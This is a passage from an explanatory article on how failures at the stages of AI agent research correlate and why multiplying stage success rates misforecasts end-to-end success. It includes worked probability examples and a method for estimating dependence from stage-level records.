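# Correlated Failures Across the Stages of AI-Run Research

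## Research stages, success rates and the meaning of independence

An AI agent that carries out a research project must design an experiment, write the code, run it, interpret the results and, usually, write them up. Failures at two or more of these stages are correlated if they occur together more often, or less often, than they would by chance. Such correlations matter mainly for forecasting. AI companies and outside evaluators publish success rates for particular parts of research, and people who want to know how close AI is to doing all of it often multiply those rates together. The product is the correct success rate for the whole project only if success at each part is unrelated to success at the others.

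### Agents, tasks and runs

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, define AI agents as language models connected to tools and run in a loop. A language model on its own only produces text in response to text. In an agent, a program passes some of that text to a tool, such as a command line or a search engine, then returns the tool's output to the model and prompts it for the next step. The loop continues until the model stops or the time or money runs out.

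A task is a piece of work with a stated goal, such as finding out whether a training trick lowers a model's error rate on a certain dataset. A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs by the same agent at the same task can go quite differently, and evaluators often do several. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, which lets people compare agents.

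The simplest method of scoring is pass or fail. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, used it to grade code changes that agents had written for existing software projects. Graders gave each change a 0 or a 1 on several points, including test coverage, documentation and formatting, and counted it as complete only if it passed on all of them.

Other benchmarks award partial credit, so an average score of 70% is not necessarily a 70% chance of success. The agent might finish seven tasks in ten, or it might do 70% of the work on every task and finish none. The rules of probability below apply only to chances of success.

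### The stages of research

Research has no official list of stages, but the lists people use are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about how its researchers use coding agents, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analyzing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI took the six phases from a taxonomy that Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, had announced in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Its proposers, Joe Kwon, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho, modelled it on O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by their tasks. They split the six categories into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it. Epoch AI presents the taxonomy as a first version and invites corrections.

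Tests of research agents commonly leave out the first stage, choosing the problem, because a person has already done it. The remaining stages are roughly design, coding, execution, analysis and sometimes writing. In measurement, a stage is a part of the task that evaluators score separately, and the borders between stages are partly a matter of judgment. Debugging, for example, counts as coding if the program crashes at once but as execution if it crashes nine hours into a training run. The choice of borders has some effect on how correlated the stages look, because splitting coding in two would produce two scores that probably rise and fall together.

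### Why people multiply

The case for multiplying the stages' success rates starts from the sound observation that research needs all of its parts. OpenAI's September post says that capabilities advance "when all the steps go right together", and that a failure at any one step can hold up everything else. The end-to-end success rate, the share of runs in which the whole task succeeds, should therefore be lower than the rate for most of the single stages. Multiplying gives a lower rate of this kind, with five stages at 90% each coming to about 59%.

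Scoring an agent on the parts of a project is also much easier than testing it on the whole. A full test takes a long time, uses a lot of computing power and produces a finished piece of research that somebody has to judge.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), contains a recent pair of such scores. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18 its agents succeeded, without human intervention, at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems and 25% of assignments to write the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users.

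The two success rates, 79% and 25%, don't determine how often an agent asked to do both jobs would succeed. Multiplying them gives about 20%, but that assumes the outcomes are independent. The rates come from different assignments, which researchers handed over on different occasions, and neither measures what happens when a single run has to do both. If both rates held for such runs, the share that succeed at both could be as low as 4% or as high as 25%. Each rate also depends on the mix of assignments. OpenAI cautioned, about a comparison over time in the same post, that researchers may have changed what they give to agents. If researchers hand over serving code only when it looks manageable, the 25% would not carry over to a project in which the agent has to write whatever code the project needs.

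### The multiplication rule and the chain rule

Two events are independent when the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. For independent events A and B, and only for them, the multiplication rule holds:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

The chain rule holds for any two events whatever:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here "B given A" means B counted only among the cases where A happened. The two rules differ only in that term, and they give the same result exactly when A makes no difference to B.

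Suppose an evaluator sets an agent 1,000 tasks, one run each, and scores two stages, design and coding. The numbers are invented.

| | Coding passed | Coding failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design passed | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Design failed | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The agent passes design in 60% of runs and coding in 50%, so the multiplication rule gives 30% for passing both. The true figure, in the first cell of the table, is 45%. The chain rule gives this figure because it uses the coding pass rate among runs that passed design. Of the 600 runs with a sound design, 450 also passed coding, which is 75%, and 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. With more stages, the chain rule also multiplies by each new stage's pass rate among the runs that passed all earlier stages.

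A multiplicative prediction, made by multiplying the stage success rates, assumes that a run succeeds exactly when every stage succeeds. This assumption is separate from independence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, state it as a convention under which an agent can never repair a failed step later, and they point out that it does not fit agents that retry a failed command or change their plan. For example, an agent may write a faulty program, notice during analysis that the numbers are absurd, and go back and fix it. If the evaluator scored the first version of the code, that run failed at coding but succeeded overall. Scoring the final version of each stage's output removes most of this problem, but a stage can still fail on a point that turns out not to matter.

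### Three kinds of success rate

In the example, "coding" already has two success rates, and evaluators often measure a third. People regularly quote one when they need another.

The stage success rate is the share of all runs that pass a stage, regardless of how they did at the other stages. For coding in the example, it is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. The 1,000 runs include those in which the agent was trying to implement a design that could not have worked. More of those runs will pass if the grader checks the code against the agent's own design than if the grader checks it against the task.

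The conditional success rate is the share of runs that pass a stage among those that passed all the earlier ones, here 75%. The chain rule uses this rate, which an evaluator can calculate only from records that track the same runs through every stage. Published results often omit these records.

To get the standalone score, the evaluator gives the agent correct inputs for the stage in place of its own earlier work. If the evaluator supplies a sound design for each of the same 1,000 tasks, and the agent does only the coding and passes 600, its standalone score is 60%. Many benchmarks that test a single skill produce standalone scores, because their builders prepared the inputs. OpenAI's figure for monitoring training runs is probably closer to a standalone score than to a stage success rate, since the agent would often be watching a run that somebody else had set up.

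Coding therefore has a stage success rate of 50%, a conditional rate of 75% and a standalone score of 60%, and all three are correct. The standalone score is higher than the stage success rate because some runs that would fail with the agent's own design succeed with a supplied one. It is lower than the conditional rate because it covers all the tasks, while the conditional rate covers only those for which the agent had already produced a sound design, which are likely to be easier. Multiplying 60% for design by the 60% standalone score for coding gives 36%, which is closer to 45% than the first attempt but still too low.

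### Where dependence comes from

Stages can depend on each other in at least three ways, and the remedies differ.

A shared cause is one weakness or circumstance that makes failure more likely at several stages at once. Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a new training method helps a model cope with data unlike its training data, and the agent takes this as a request to raise the score on the standard test. It designs an experiment around that test, writes code to measure the score, and reports a gain in its analysis. Every stage fails the assignment for the same reason. Splitting the work between several agents does not necessarily help. Lin and colleagues note that agents may share training histories, so their agreement may reflect shared errors. A reviewing agent built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may well misread the request in the same way.

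An inherited error is a failure at one stage caused by faulty output from an earlier one. For example, an agent preparing data might let some of the test examples slip into the training set. The training run finishes normally, and the agent analyzes the results with the right statistics and a sensible chart, but its conclusion is worthless because the model had already seen some of the answers. With clean data, the agent would have passed the analysis stage. Lin and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which each step of an agent's work builds on the agent's own previous outputs, so errors at different steps are correlated.

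Some tasks are easier than others at every stage. One task might ask an agent to repeat a well-known result on a small public dataset, with good documentation and hundreds of similar programs online. Another might use an obscure dataset in which half the files have no description, to study an effect so small that it is hard to distinguish from noise. Design, coding and analysis will all tend to go well on the first task and badly on the second, even if no stage affects another. If the two kinds of task are pooled, success at one stage will therefore be correlated with success at the next.

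These mechanisms can operate in the same run, and different ones can produce similar tables of results. The results of the 1,000 runs above could have come from inherited errors, a mixture of easy and hard tasks, or both. Dependence can also be negative, meaning that success at one stage makes success at another less likely. For example, an agent with a fixed budget that spends most of it on a careful design may have too little left to debug its code.

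### Independent with respect to what

Dependence between two stages can come from differences between tasks, models or runs, so a claim that the stages are independent is incomplete unless it specifies what is held fixed. Statisticians call this kind of independence conditional independence. Two results that are closely related when a third factor varies may be unrelated once that factor is fixed.

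Success at different stages can be correlated because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half of the 1,000 tasks are easy and half are hard. On the easy tasks, the agent passes design 90% of the time and, when it has a sound design, passes coding 90% of the time. On the hard tasks, both rates are 30%. Suppose also that within each half, success at design is unrelated to how the agent would do at coding from a supplied design. Multiplying the two rates within each half then gives the correct rate of passing both stages, which is 81% for the easy tasks and 9% for the hard ones. These average to the 45% in the table. Multiplying the overall rates of 60% and 60% gives only 36%, because the overall rates mix the two halves. The stages are independent within each half but dependent across the whole collection.

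The same thing happens when an evaluator pools runs from a strong model and a weak one. The strong model supplies most of the passes at every stage and the weak one most of the failures, so the stages look dependent even if they are independent within each model. Average scores on coding and analysis may likewise rise together almost perfectly across twenty models, but that would not show that a single model's coding and analysis failures fall on the same tasks.

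Holding the run fixed, the least familiar of the three, can mean restarting the agent from a saved copy of a half-finished run. The copy contains the agent's plan, files and notes, including any misreading of the goal. An evaluator can restart from that copy fifty times and score the coding and the analysis each time. The two scores might be unrelated across these restarts, with one depending on a lucky fix and the other on a lucky choice of chart. They could still be strongly related across fresh runs, because the agent misreads the goal at the start of some runs but not others.

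Which of these versions matters depends on the forecast. A forecast of how often a given model will complete projects of many kinds should hold the model fixed and let the tasks vary, so all the variation in task difficulty counts. If the forecast is about one project, repeated until it works, the task is fixed too, and only dependence between runs at that task matters.

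## How dependence changes the predicted success rate

When failures at different stages tend to occur in the same runs, fewer runs contain any failure, so the end-to-end success rate is higher than the product of the stage success rates. It is lower than that product when failures tend to occur in different runs. The size of the difference depends on the strength and cause of the dependence.

### Two stages

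Give a run a score of 1 for a stage it passes and 0 for a stage it fails. Over many runs, the average scores at two stages are the stage success rates, p₁ and p₂. Multiplying a run's two scores gives 1 only if the run passed both stages, so the average of these products is the probability of passing both. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is P(both) − p₁p₂. The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

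P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Lin and colleagues state this formula for two steps of an agent's work. For pass-or-fail results, ρ is also called the phi coefficient. When the stages are independent, ρ is zero and the formula reduces to the multiplication rule.

In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, with stage rates of 60% and 50%, the second term accounts for the 15-point gap between the product and the true success rate. The two standard deviations multiply to 0.245, so ρ is 0.15 / 0.245, or 0.61. The second term can add the most, up to 25 points, when both rates are near 50%, but it can add at most one point when both are 99%.

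Lin and colleagues illustrate the extremes with an agent whose two steps both depend on a single toss of a fair coin. If heads makes both steps succeed and tails makes both fail, each step succeeds half the time and so does the whole run, although the product of the two rates is 25%. If heads instead makes step 1 succeed and step 2 fail, and tails does the reverse, the rates and their product stay the same but no run succeeds.

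Many systems have an agent report, at each step, the probability that the step is correct. These scores are calibrated if steps with a reported confidence of 70% are correct 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The coin example proves that calibrated scores for the steps don't guarantee a calibrated forecast for the run. An agent that always reports 50% is calibrated at each step, but multiplying its scores gives 25%, when the true success rate is 50% in one version and zero in the other. Positive dependence alone makes the product too low, so if the product is far too high, the agent is probably overconfident at individual steps or something else has gone wrong.

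### The widest range that the stage rates allow

Suppose a research task has five stages and an agent passes each one in 80% of its runs. If the stages are independent, the end-to-end success rate is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Without independence, the five rates allow a wide range of results. The best case puts all the failures into the same 20% of runs, and the other 80% of runs pass everything. The worst case spreads the failures over as many runs as possible. Since five stages each fail in 20% of runs, there are just enough failures to give every run exactly one, and then no run succeeds. In general, for m stages,

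max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all stages) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, which Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) apply to chains of AI agents in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. Both limits are attainable, so narrowing the range requires more information than the separate stage rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues also point out that the lower limit is zero whenever the average stage rate is at most 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of stages. This threshold is 80% for five stages and 95% for twenty. Even very good stage rates may therefore not rule out a long project failing on every run.

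A range from 0% to 80% is too wide to be a useful forecast, but any particular cause of dependence narrows it a great deal. The usual causes raise the predicted success rate above 33%.

### A shared cause

Suppose that the agent misreads the goal at the start of 10% of its runs and that every stage then fails. In the other 90% of runs the stages are independent. For each stage to have an overall rate of 80%, its rate in those other runs must be 0.8 / 0.9, or 88.9%. The end-to-end success rate is

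0.9 × 0.889⁵ = 0.50

Multiplying the stage rates still gives 33%, because it counts the same misreading five times. Each stage's success rate already includes the 10% loss, so the product contains 0.9⁵, or 0.59, instead of the correct single factor of 0.9.

The end-to-end success rate rises with the share of failures that the cause accounts for. If the agent misread the goal in 15% of runs and each stage's success rate stayed at 80%, the end-to-end rate would be 63%. If it misread the goal in 20% of runs, the misreading would account for every failure, and the end-to-end rate would reach its upper limit of 80%.

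### Tasks of varying difficulty

In the next case, no goal is misread, but tasks vary in difficulty, as in the earlier mixture of easy and hard ones. On any one task, the five stages pass independently, each with probability p, so the agent completes the task with probability p⁵. Across tasks, p varies but averages 80%.

If half the tasks have a pass rate of 100% at each of the five stages and the other half have 60%, the agent always completes tasks in the first half and completes those in the second with probability 0.6⁵, or 8%. Its average success rate is 54%, compared with 33% if every task had a pass rate of 80%. The mixture has a higher success rate because raising the pass rate p from 80% to 100% adds 67 points to p⁵, while lowering it from 80% to 60% subtracts only 25.

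The same thing happens with any variation in p, because the curve of p⁵ is convex, meaning it gets steeper as p grows. By Jensen's inequality, the average of p⁵ is at least the fifth power of the average of p. With two stages, the average of p² exceeds the square of the average of p by exactly the variance of p, which is positive unless all tasks are equally hard.

This argument assumes that tasks that are harder at one stage tend to be harder at the others. If each stage has its own pass rate on each task, the gap for two stages is the covariance of their pass rates across tasks. The covariance is probably positive in most collections, since an obscure dataset makes every stage harder. It could be negative in a collection where the tasks that require an ingenious design need only a few lines of code.

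Statisticians usually describe this kind of variation with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α / (α + β). A Beta(1.6, 0.4) distribution has an average of 0.8. About half of the tasks have a pass rate above 90%, and about 13% have one below 50%. The average of p⁵ has a simple form. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives it for the chance that a model solves a coding problem on every one of several attempts, and the same formula covers several stages that share a pass rate:

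(1.6 / 2) × (2.6 / 3) × (3.6 / 4) × (4.6 / 5) × (5.6 / 6) = 0.54

Each factor is the conditional success rate for one stage. The table compares these rates with those in the other two versions of the example.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stages | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Shared cause in 10% of runs | 80% | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% | 50% |
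| Pass rate varies as Beta(1.6, 0.4) | 80% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 93% | 54% |

If the shared cause of failure is that the agent misread the goal, the chance of passing the next stage rises after the first pass and then stays constant, because one pass proves that the agent did not misread it. If tasks vary in difficulty, each pass is further evidence that the task is easy, so the chance of passing keeps rising as the run goes on. This matters when interpreting success rates on longer tasks.

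The two examples also show that a stronger correlation between stages does not always mean a higher end-to-end success rate. The correlation between any two stages is 0.33 in the varying-difficulty example and 0.44 in the shared-cause example, but the varying-difficulty example has the higher end-to-end rate. The 0.33 is 1 / (α + β + 1), which follows from the variance formula for the Beta distribution that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) sets out. With more than two stages, the pass rates and the correlations between pairs do not determine the end-to-end rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct a case with three stages, each with a 60% pass rate, in which every pair of stages succeeds together 46.5% of the time. Two different patterns of failure fit those figures exactly, and they give end-to-end rates of 39% and 33%.

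Pass rates seem to vary more across real tasks than in the Beta(1.6, 0.4) example. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* fitted Beta distributions to the results of 16 models on 99 coding problems, with five runs each, and found both parameters far below 1, which means that most problems have a pass rate near 0 or 1. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) also describes success rates concentrated near 0 and 1. In the limiting case, where 80% of tasks have a pass rate of 1 and the rest have a pass rate of 0, the five-stage agent would reach the Fréchet–Hoeffding maximum of 80%.

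A result on customer-service agents shows how much dependence can matter. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o completed retail tasks 61% of the time on a single attempt, and succeeded on all eight attempts at the same task 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% success rate, eight successes in a row would happen about 2% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the agent could do some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Different stages of a research project probably have less in common than eight attempts at one task, but the same arithmetic applies.

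### Inherited errors

Inherited errors also make the product too low, but for a different reason. Suppose 70% of runs pass stage 1, 80% of those pass stage 2, and runs that fail stage 1 never pass stage 2. The stage 2 success rate is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The end-to-end rate is also 56%, because every run that passes stage 2 also passed stage 1. Multiplying the two stage success rates counts the stage 1 failures twice and gives 0.7 × 0.56, or about 39%.

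The failures at stage 1 are in this product twice, once in the 70% and again in the 56%. The double counting gets much worse with more stages. If an agent passes each of five stages 80% of the time when it has correct inputs, and any failure ruins everything after it, the stage success rates are 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% and 33%. The end-to-end rate is 33%, because a run can pass the last stage only if it passed all the earlier ones, but multiplying the five rates gives 3.5%.

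Standalone scores avoid the problem. All five would be 80%, and multiplying them gives the right answer of 33%, but only because the example has no other source of dependence, such as varying difficulty.

Failed runs often fit this model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failures of multi-agent systems and found that the original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorts the failures of such systems into four stages and reports that 67% of failed runs failed at two or more of them. One late stage, in which the agents combine their results, never failed alone. Inherited errors would produce this pattern, but a shared cause could too.

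### When the product is a valid lower bound

Forecasters sometimes defend multiplication as a cautious estimate. Whether it is one depends on which rates they multiply.

For stage success rates, the product is a valid lower bound if passing all the earlier stages never makes the next one less likely. The chain rule multiplies conditional success rates, so if each of those is at least as high as the corresponding stage success rate, the true figure is at least as high as the product. Lin and colleagues give the gap at each stage k as

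conditional rate − stage rate = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − R) / R)

Here R is the share of runs that passed every stage before k, and ρₖ is the correlation between passing stage k and having passed all the earlier ones. The last factor grows as R falls, so the same correlation has a larger effect late in a project. Suppose the stage rate is 80% and ρₖ is 0.1. The conditional rate is then 2 percentage points above the stage rate when R is 80%, and 12 points above it when R is 10%.

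They also show that the error of the product is never larger than the sum of the absolute values of these gaps. In the shared-cause example, the sum is 36 points and the true error is 17. The sum quickly becomes too large to be useful. In a typical case with twenty steps, Lin and colleagues find that it exceeds 100 points once the correlations reach about 0.13.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that keep a correct intermediate result and build on it instead of starting again. It gives a condition for a lower bound on the success rate that doesn't depend on the sign of any correlation. Suppose the agent passes stage 1 with probability at least r₁, and passes stage 2 with probability at least r₂ from every correct result that stage 1 might produce. Its success rate at stage 2, given success at stage 1, is an average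 of rates that are all at least r₂, so it is also at least r₂. By the chain rule, the agent passes both stages with probability at least r₁ × r₂. The argument extends to any number of stages, provided that correct work at all of them adds up to a correct final result. An agent with at least an 80% chance of passing each of five stages, whatever correct inputs it gets, has at least about a 33% chance of completing a run correctly.

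Ordinary standalone scores don't meet this condition, because they average over inputs the evaluator chose. An agent might pass coding 80% of the time with the evaluator's short, conventional designs but only 60% of the time with its own, which are correct but more elaborate. Liu and colleagues also note that a correct intermediate answer can leave out information the next step needs. For example, if a sound experimental design doesn't record why a dataset was excluded, the agent might put the dataset back in during coding.

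In one large test, multiplying standalone scores greatly underestimated success on long chains of subtasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that involve sending requests to simulated online services, with each subtask given alone and also in chains of up to 20. For chains of two, the product of the standalone scores matched the observed success rate almost exactly. For the longest chains, excluding some that no model could do, the product was 41% and the observed rate was 74%. Wan and colleagues give two likely reasons. A model that handles the early parts of one simulated service tends to handle the later parts, which is positive dependence. The grader also checked only the final subtask and the earlier results it depended on, so an agent could pass the chain without passing every subtask. Wan and colleagues don't say how much of the gap each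 reason explains, so the 33 points are not a measurement of dependence.

### When the product is too high

Even weak negative correlations between stages can greatly lower the end-to-end success rate. In the worst case for the five-stage agent, every run fails exactly one stage, and the correlation between any two stages is only −0.25. That correlation lowers the chance of passing both stages in a pair from 64% to 60%, but the end-to-end rate falls from 33% to zero. A fixed budget could push a research agent toward negative dependence. Exactly one failure per run is unlikely, but a milder version of this pattern would be hard to notice in the pairwise figures.

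Multiplying standalone scores can also overestimate the success rate, because standalone tests use clean inputs, while an agent's own output may have a flaw that the grader for that stage doesn't check. Suppose an agent scores 80% on data preparation and 80% on analysis when it gets clean data, but a quarter of the datasets that pass the first check contain leaked test examples, which always ruin the conclusions. The product of the two scores is 64%. In full runs, the agent passes analysis after only 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of its successful data preparations, so it completes 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of runs.

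Supplying inputs can remove a shared cause in the same way. In the shared-cause example, a supplied design might make the goal so clear that the agent never misreads it. Each stage would then have a standalone score of 89%, and the product of the five scores would be 55%, higher than the true 50%. If supplied inputs could not fix the cause, as with ignorance of the subject, the standalone scores would stay at 80% and their product would be too low.

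The benchmark by Wan and colleagues includes subtasks that were solved alone but not when chained together. None of the 19 models completed any of 18 of the chains, despite 95 attempts at each. Before a subtask entered the benchmark, an automated solver had to complete it alone in at least three of ten attempts. The grader for these 18 chains checked intermediate steps that the shortened instructions did not mention, although a reference solution did pass. Wan and colleagues leave open whether the missing instructions or the difficulty of the chains caused the failures, which appeared only after they assembled the subtasks.

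Another error comes from scoring each stage by the best of several attempts and then multiplying the scores. Suppose an agent solves each of two independent subproblems half the time. In three attempts it solves a given subproblem at least once with probability 87.5%, and multiplying the two figures gives 77%. But that includes cases where one attempt solves the first subproblem and a different attempt solves the second. A single attempt solves both with probability 25%, so the chance that at least one of three does is only 58%. Liu and colleagues prove that, for independent subproblems and at least two attempts, the product is too high whenever both success rates are strictly between 0 and 1.

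Agents sometimes complete fewer long tasks than multiplying the success rates of the parts would predict, but correlation is not necessarily the cause. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks of different lengths. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 76% of the short tasks. Counting a long task as about four short ones, they predicted that it would complete 33% of the long tasks, but it completed 22%. They conclude that errors are positively correlated across steps, because a confused agent tends to stay confused, and that this makes failure on long tasks exponentially more likely than if errors were independent.

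The conclusion has the wrong sign, because positive correlation raises the chance of passing every step if each step's success rate stays the same. Staying confused after the first mistake doesn't change this, since a run that needs every step to be right has already failed by then. The expression for the probability of failure is also wrong, because it exceeds 1 when there are enough steps. A better explanation is that the steps of long tasks are harder than short tasks, or that agents get worse as a run goes on. In both cases, the chance of passing a step after passing all the earlier ones falls below the success rate on short tasks, so multiplying the short-task rate overestimates success on long tasks.

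When agents can repair their mistakes, one that stays confused will do worse than one that recovers. The same correlation between failures can then help or harm, depending on how many failures a run can survive.

### Retries and self-review

The probability that two stages both fail is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + P(both pass). Substituting the two-stage formula gives

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

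Positive correlation raises the chance that both fail by the same amount as it raises the chance that both succeed. In a chain of stages, this improves the success rate, since a second failure makes no difference to a run that has already failed. With a backup, correlation lowers the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, because the backup is needed only when the first attempt fails, and it is then more likely to fail too.

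Retries are the simplest backup. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts and gets three attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If instead the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, it completes 50% of them no matter how many attempts it gets.

Most collections lie between these two. If pass rates vary as Beta(0.5, 0.5), which also has an average of 50%, the formula in *When More Sampling Hurts* gives a success rate of 69% after three attempts and 82% after ten. Ten independent attempts would give 99.9%. Each retry helps less than the one before because the remaining unsolved tasks are mostly hard.

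Liu and colleagues found that the benefit of repeated attempts varied widely in an arithmetic test with up to 32 attempts per problem. A small DeepSeek model solved 8% of certain addition problems in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. A larger model solved 14% of six-digit multiplication problems in base 7 on the first attempt and 84% within 32. If every problem had had the same 14% chance of being solved on each attempt, the success rate within 32 attempts would have been over 99%. The small model never succeeded on multiplication of seven or more digits.

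*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes running many copies of a model and taking a majority vote. It first assumes that their errors are independent because each copy uses a different random seed, then considers what happens when that assumption is relaxed. A new seed changes the words a model picks, but the copies still share the same task and training, which make several attempts fail together.

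Retries also need a person or program that can recognise a success. Liu and colleagues analyse an agent that retries a stage until a checker accepts the result. More attempts make the agent less likely to run out of tries, but they don't change the share of accepted results that are wrong. To guarantee an end-to-end success rate of 80% over five stages, that share must be below 4.4% at each stage, however many retries the agent has.

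Dependence also matters when an agent reviews its own work. Suppose that a coding agent makes a serious mistake in 20% of its programs and that a reviewing agent misjudges 20% of them. If the two are independent, 4% of all programs will be bad and still pass review. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two copies of one model worked in sequence. On 90% of the jobs where either copy failed, both did, and the correlation between their failures was 0.92. Their second agent was not a reviewer, so the correlation may be different for review. If it were the same, 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.16, or about 19%, of all programs would be bad and still pass, so the review would catch almost none of the bad programs.

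A research project contains both chains and backups, since an agent has to get through every stage but can often go back and fix an earlier one. Without repairs, the five-stage agent would succeed in 33% of runs if its stages were independent and in 50% with the shared cause. If it could repair up to two failed stages per run, those rates would rise to 94% and 89%. The shared cause now lowers the success rate because the agent can't repair the runs in which all five stages failed. As research agents get better at repairing isolated mistakes, shared causes should therefore account for a growing share of their remaining failures.

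### What improving one stage is worth

Multiplying the stage success rates can also mislead a developer about what to work on. Under independence, making one of the five stages perfect removes a factor of 0.8 and raises the end-to-end rate from 33% to 41%, an improvement of a quarter. With the shared cause, perfect coding skill doesn't help in runs where the agent has misread the goal, so the coding stage's success rate rises from 80% to only 90%. The end-to-end rate then rises from 50% to 56%, an improvement of an eighth.

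The developer could instead remove the shared cause and leave the agent's skill at each stage as it was.

| | True end-to-end rate | Product of stage rates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-cause example | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Coding made perfect | 56.2% | 36.9% |
| Shared cause removed | 55.5% | 55.5% |

The two improvements raise the agent's actual success rate by almost the same amount, but the product of the stage scores rises by 4 points after the first and by 23 points after the second. Someone who tracked progress by multiplying published stage scores would see a large jump when developers fixed the shared cause, although the agent completed only 5 or 6 more projects in every hundred. Most of that jump would come from the product becoming a correct forecast of the success rate.

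Inherited errors can also make the wrong stage look like the weak point. In the earlier example, stage 2 has the lower success rate, at 56% compared with 70% for stage 1. If the agent never failed stage 2 when it had correct inputs, the end-to-end rate would rise from 56% to 70%. If it never failed stage 1, the end-to-end rate would rise to 80%, and stage 2's score would rise by 24 points without any work on that stage.

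## How to estimate dependence from stage results

Estimating the dependence between stages takes little more than counting, but the records must show whether each run passed or failed at every stage, along with its model and task. From these records, an analyst can estimate how strongly two stages depend on each other and, with enough repeated runs, how much of that dependence comes from the tasks, the models and the runs.

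### The records

A few rows of such a file might look like this.

| Model | Task | Run | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 1 | Design | Pass |
| A | 17 | 1 | Execution | Fail |
| A | 17 | 1 | Analysis | Not reached |
| A | 17 | 2 | Design | Pass |
| A | 17 | 2 | Execution | Pass |

Three models, 100 tasks, three runs and four stages give 3,600 rows. Two more columns are useful, one for whether the agent worked from its own earlier output or from inputs the evaluator supplied, and one for who or what did the scoring. Without the input column, an analyst can easily mix stage success rates with standalone scores.

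Estimating dependence requires knowing which run each stage result came from, because the same stage success rates are compatible with a wide range of end-to-end rates. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents recover from failures by restarting them many times from saved copies of half-finished tasks. They then shuffled which saved copy each result belonged to. This changed between 8% and 13% of their case-by-case conclusions, even though each recovery method's total number of successes stayed the same.

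If a benchmark gives partial credit, the analyst also has to choose a pass mark, preferably before seeing the results. A mark that nearly every run clears, or nearly every run misses, leaves very little variation to correlate.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, and an evaluator scores design and execution.

| | Execution passed | Execution failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
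| Design passed | 46 | 24 | 70 |
| Design failed | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The first step is to compare the share of runs that pass both stages with the product of the two stage success rates. The product is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%, and the true share is 46%. The difference of 4 percentage points is the covariance.

The phi coefficient rescales that difference:

φ = (0.46 − 0.42) / √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.18

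The odds ratio compares the odds of passing execution in the two rows. The odds are 46 to 24, or 1.92, after a sound design and 14 to 16, or 0.875, after a failed design. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.2. Independent stages have an odds ratio of 1.

A hundred tasks are not quite enough to rule out chance here. The log odds ratio has a standard error of about √(1/46 + 1/24 + 1/14 + 1/16), or 0.44, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.9 to 5.2, which includes 1.

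For three or more stages, the rows of the table can be "passed every earlier stage" and "failed at least one", and the columns can be the result at the next stage. The phi coefficient of this table is the correlation ρₖ in Lin and colleagues' formula for the error of the product. The analyst should also count the runs that passed every stage, because the correlations between pairs of stages don't determine that number.

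### What to hold fixed

The table does not explain why the two stages go together. Suppose that 50 of the 100 tasks are easy and 50 are hard.

| | Tasks | Design passed | Execution passed | Both passed | Product of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Hard | 50 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 60 | 46 | 42 |

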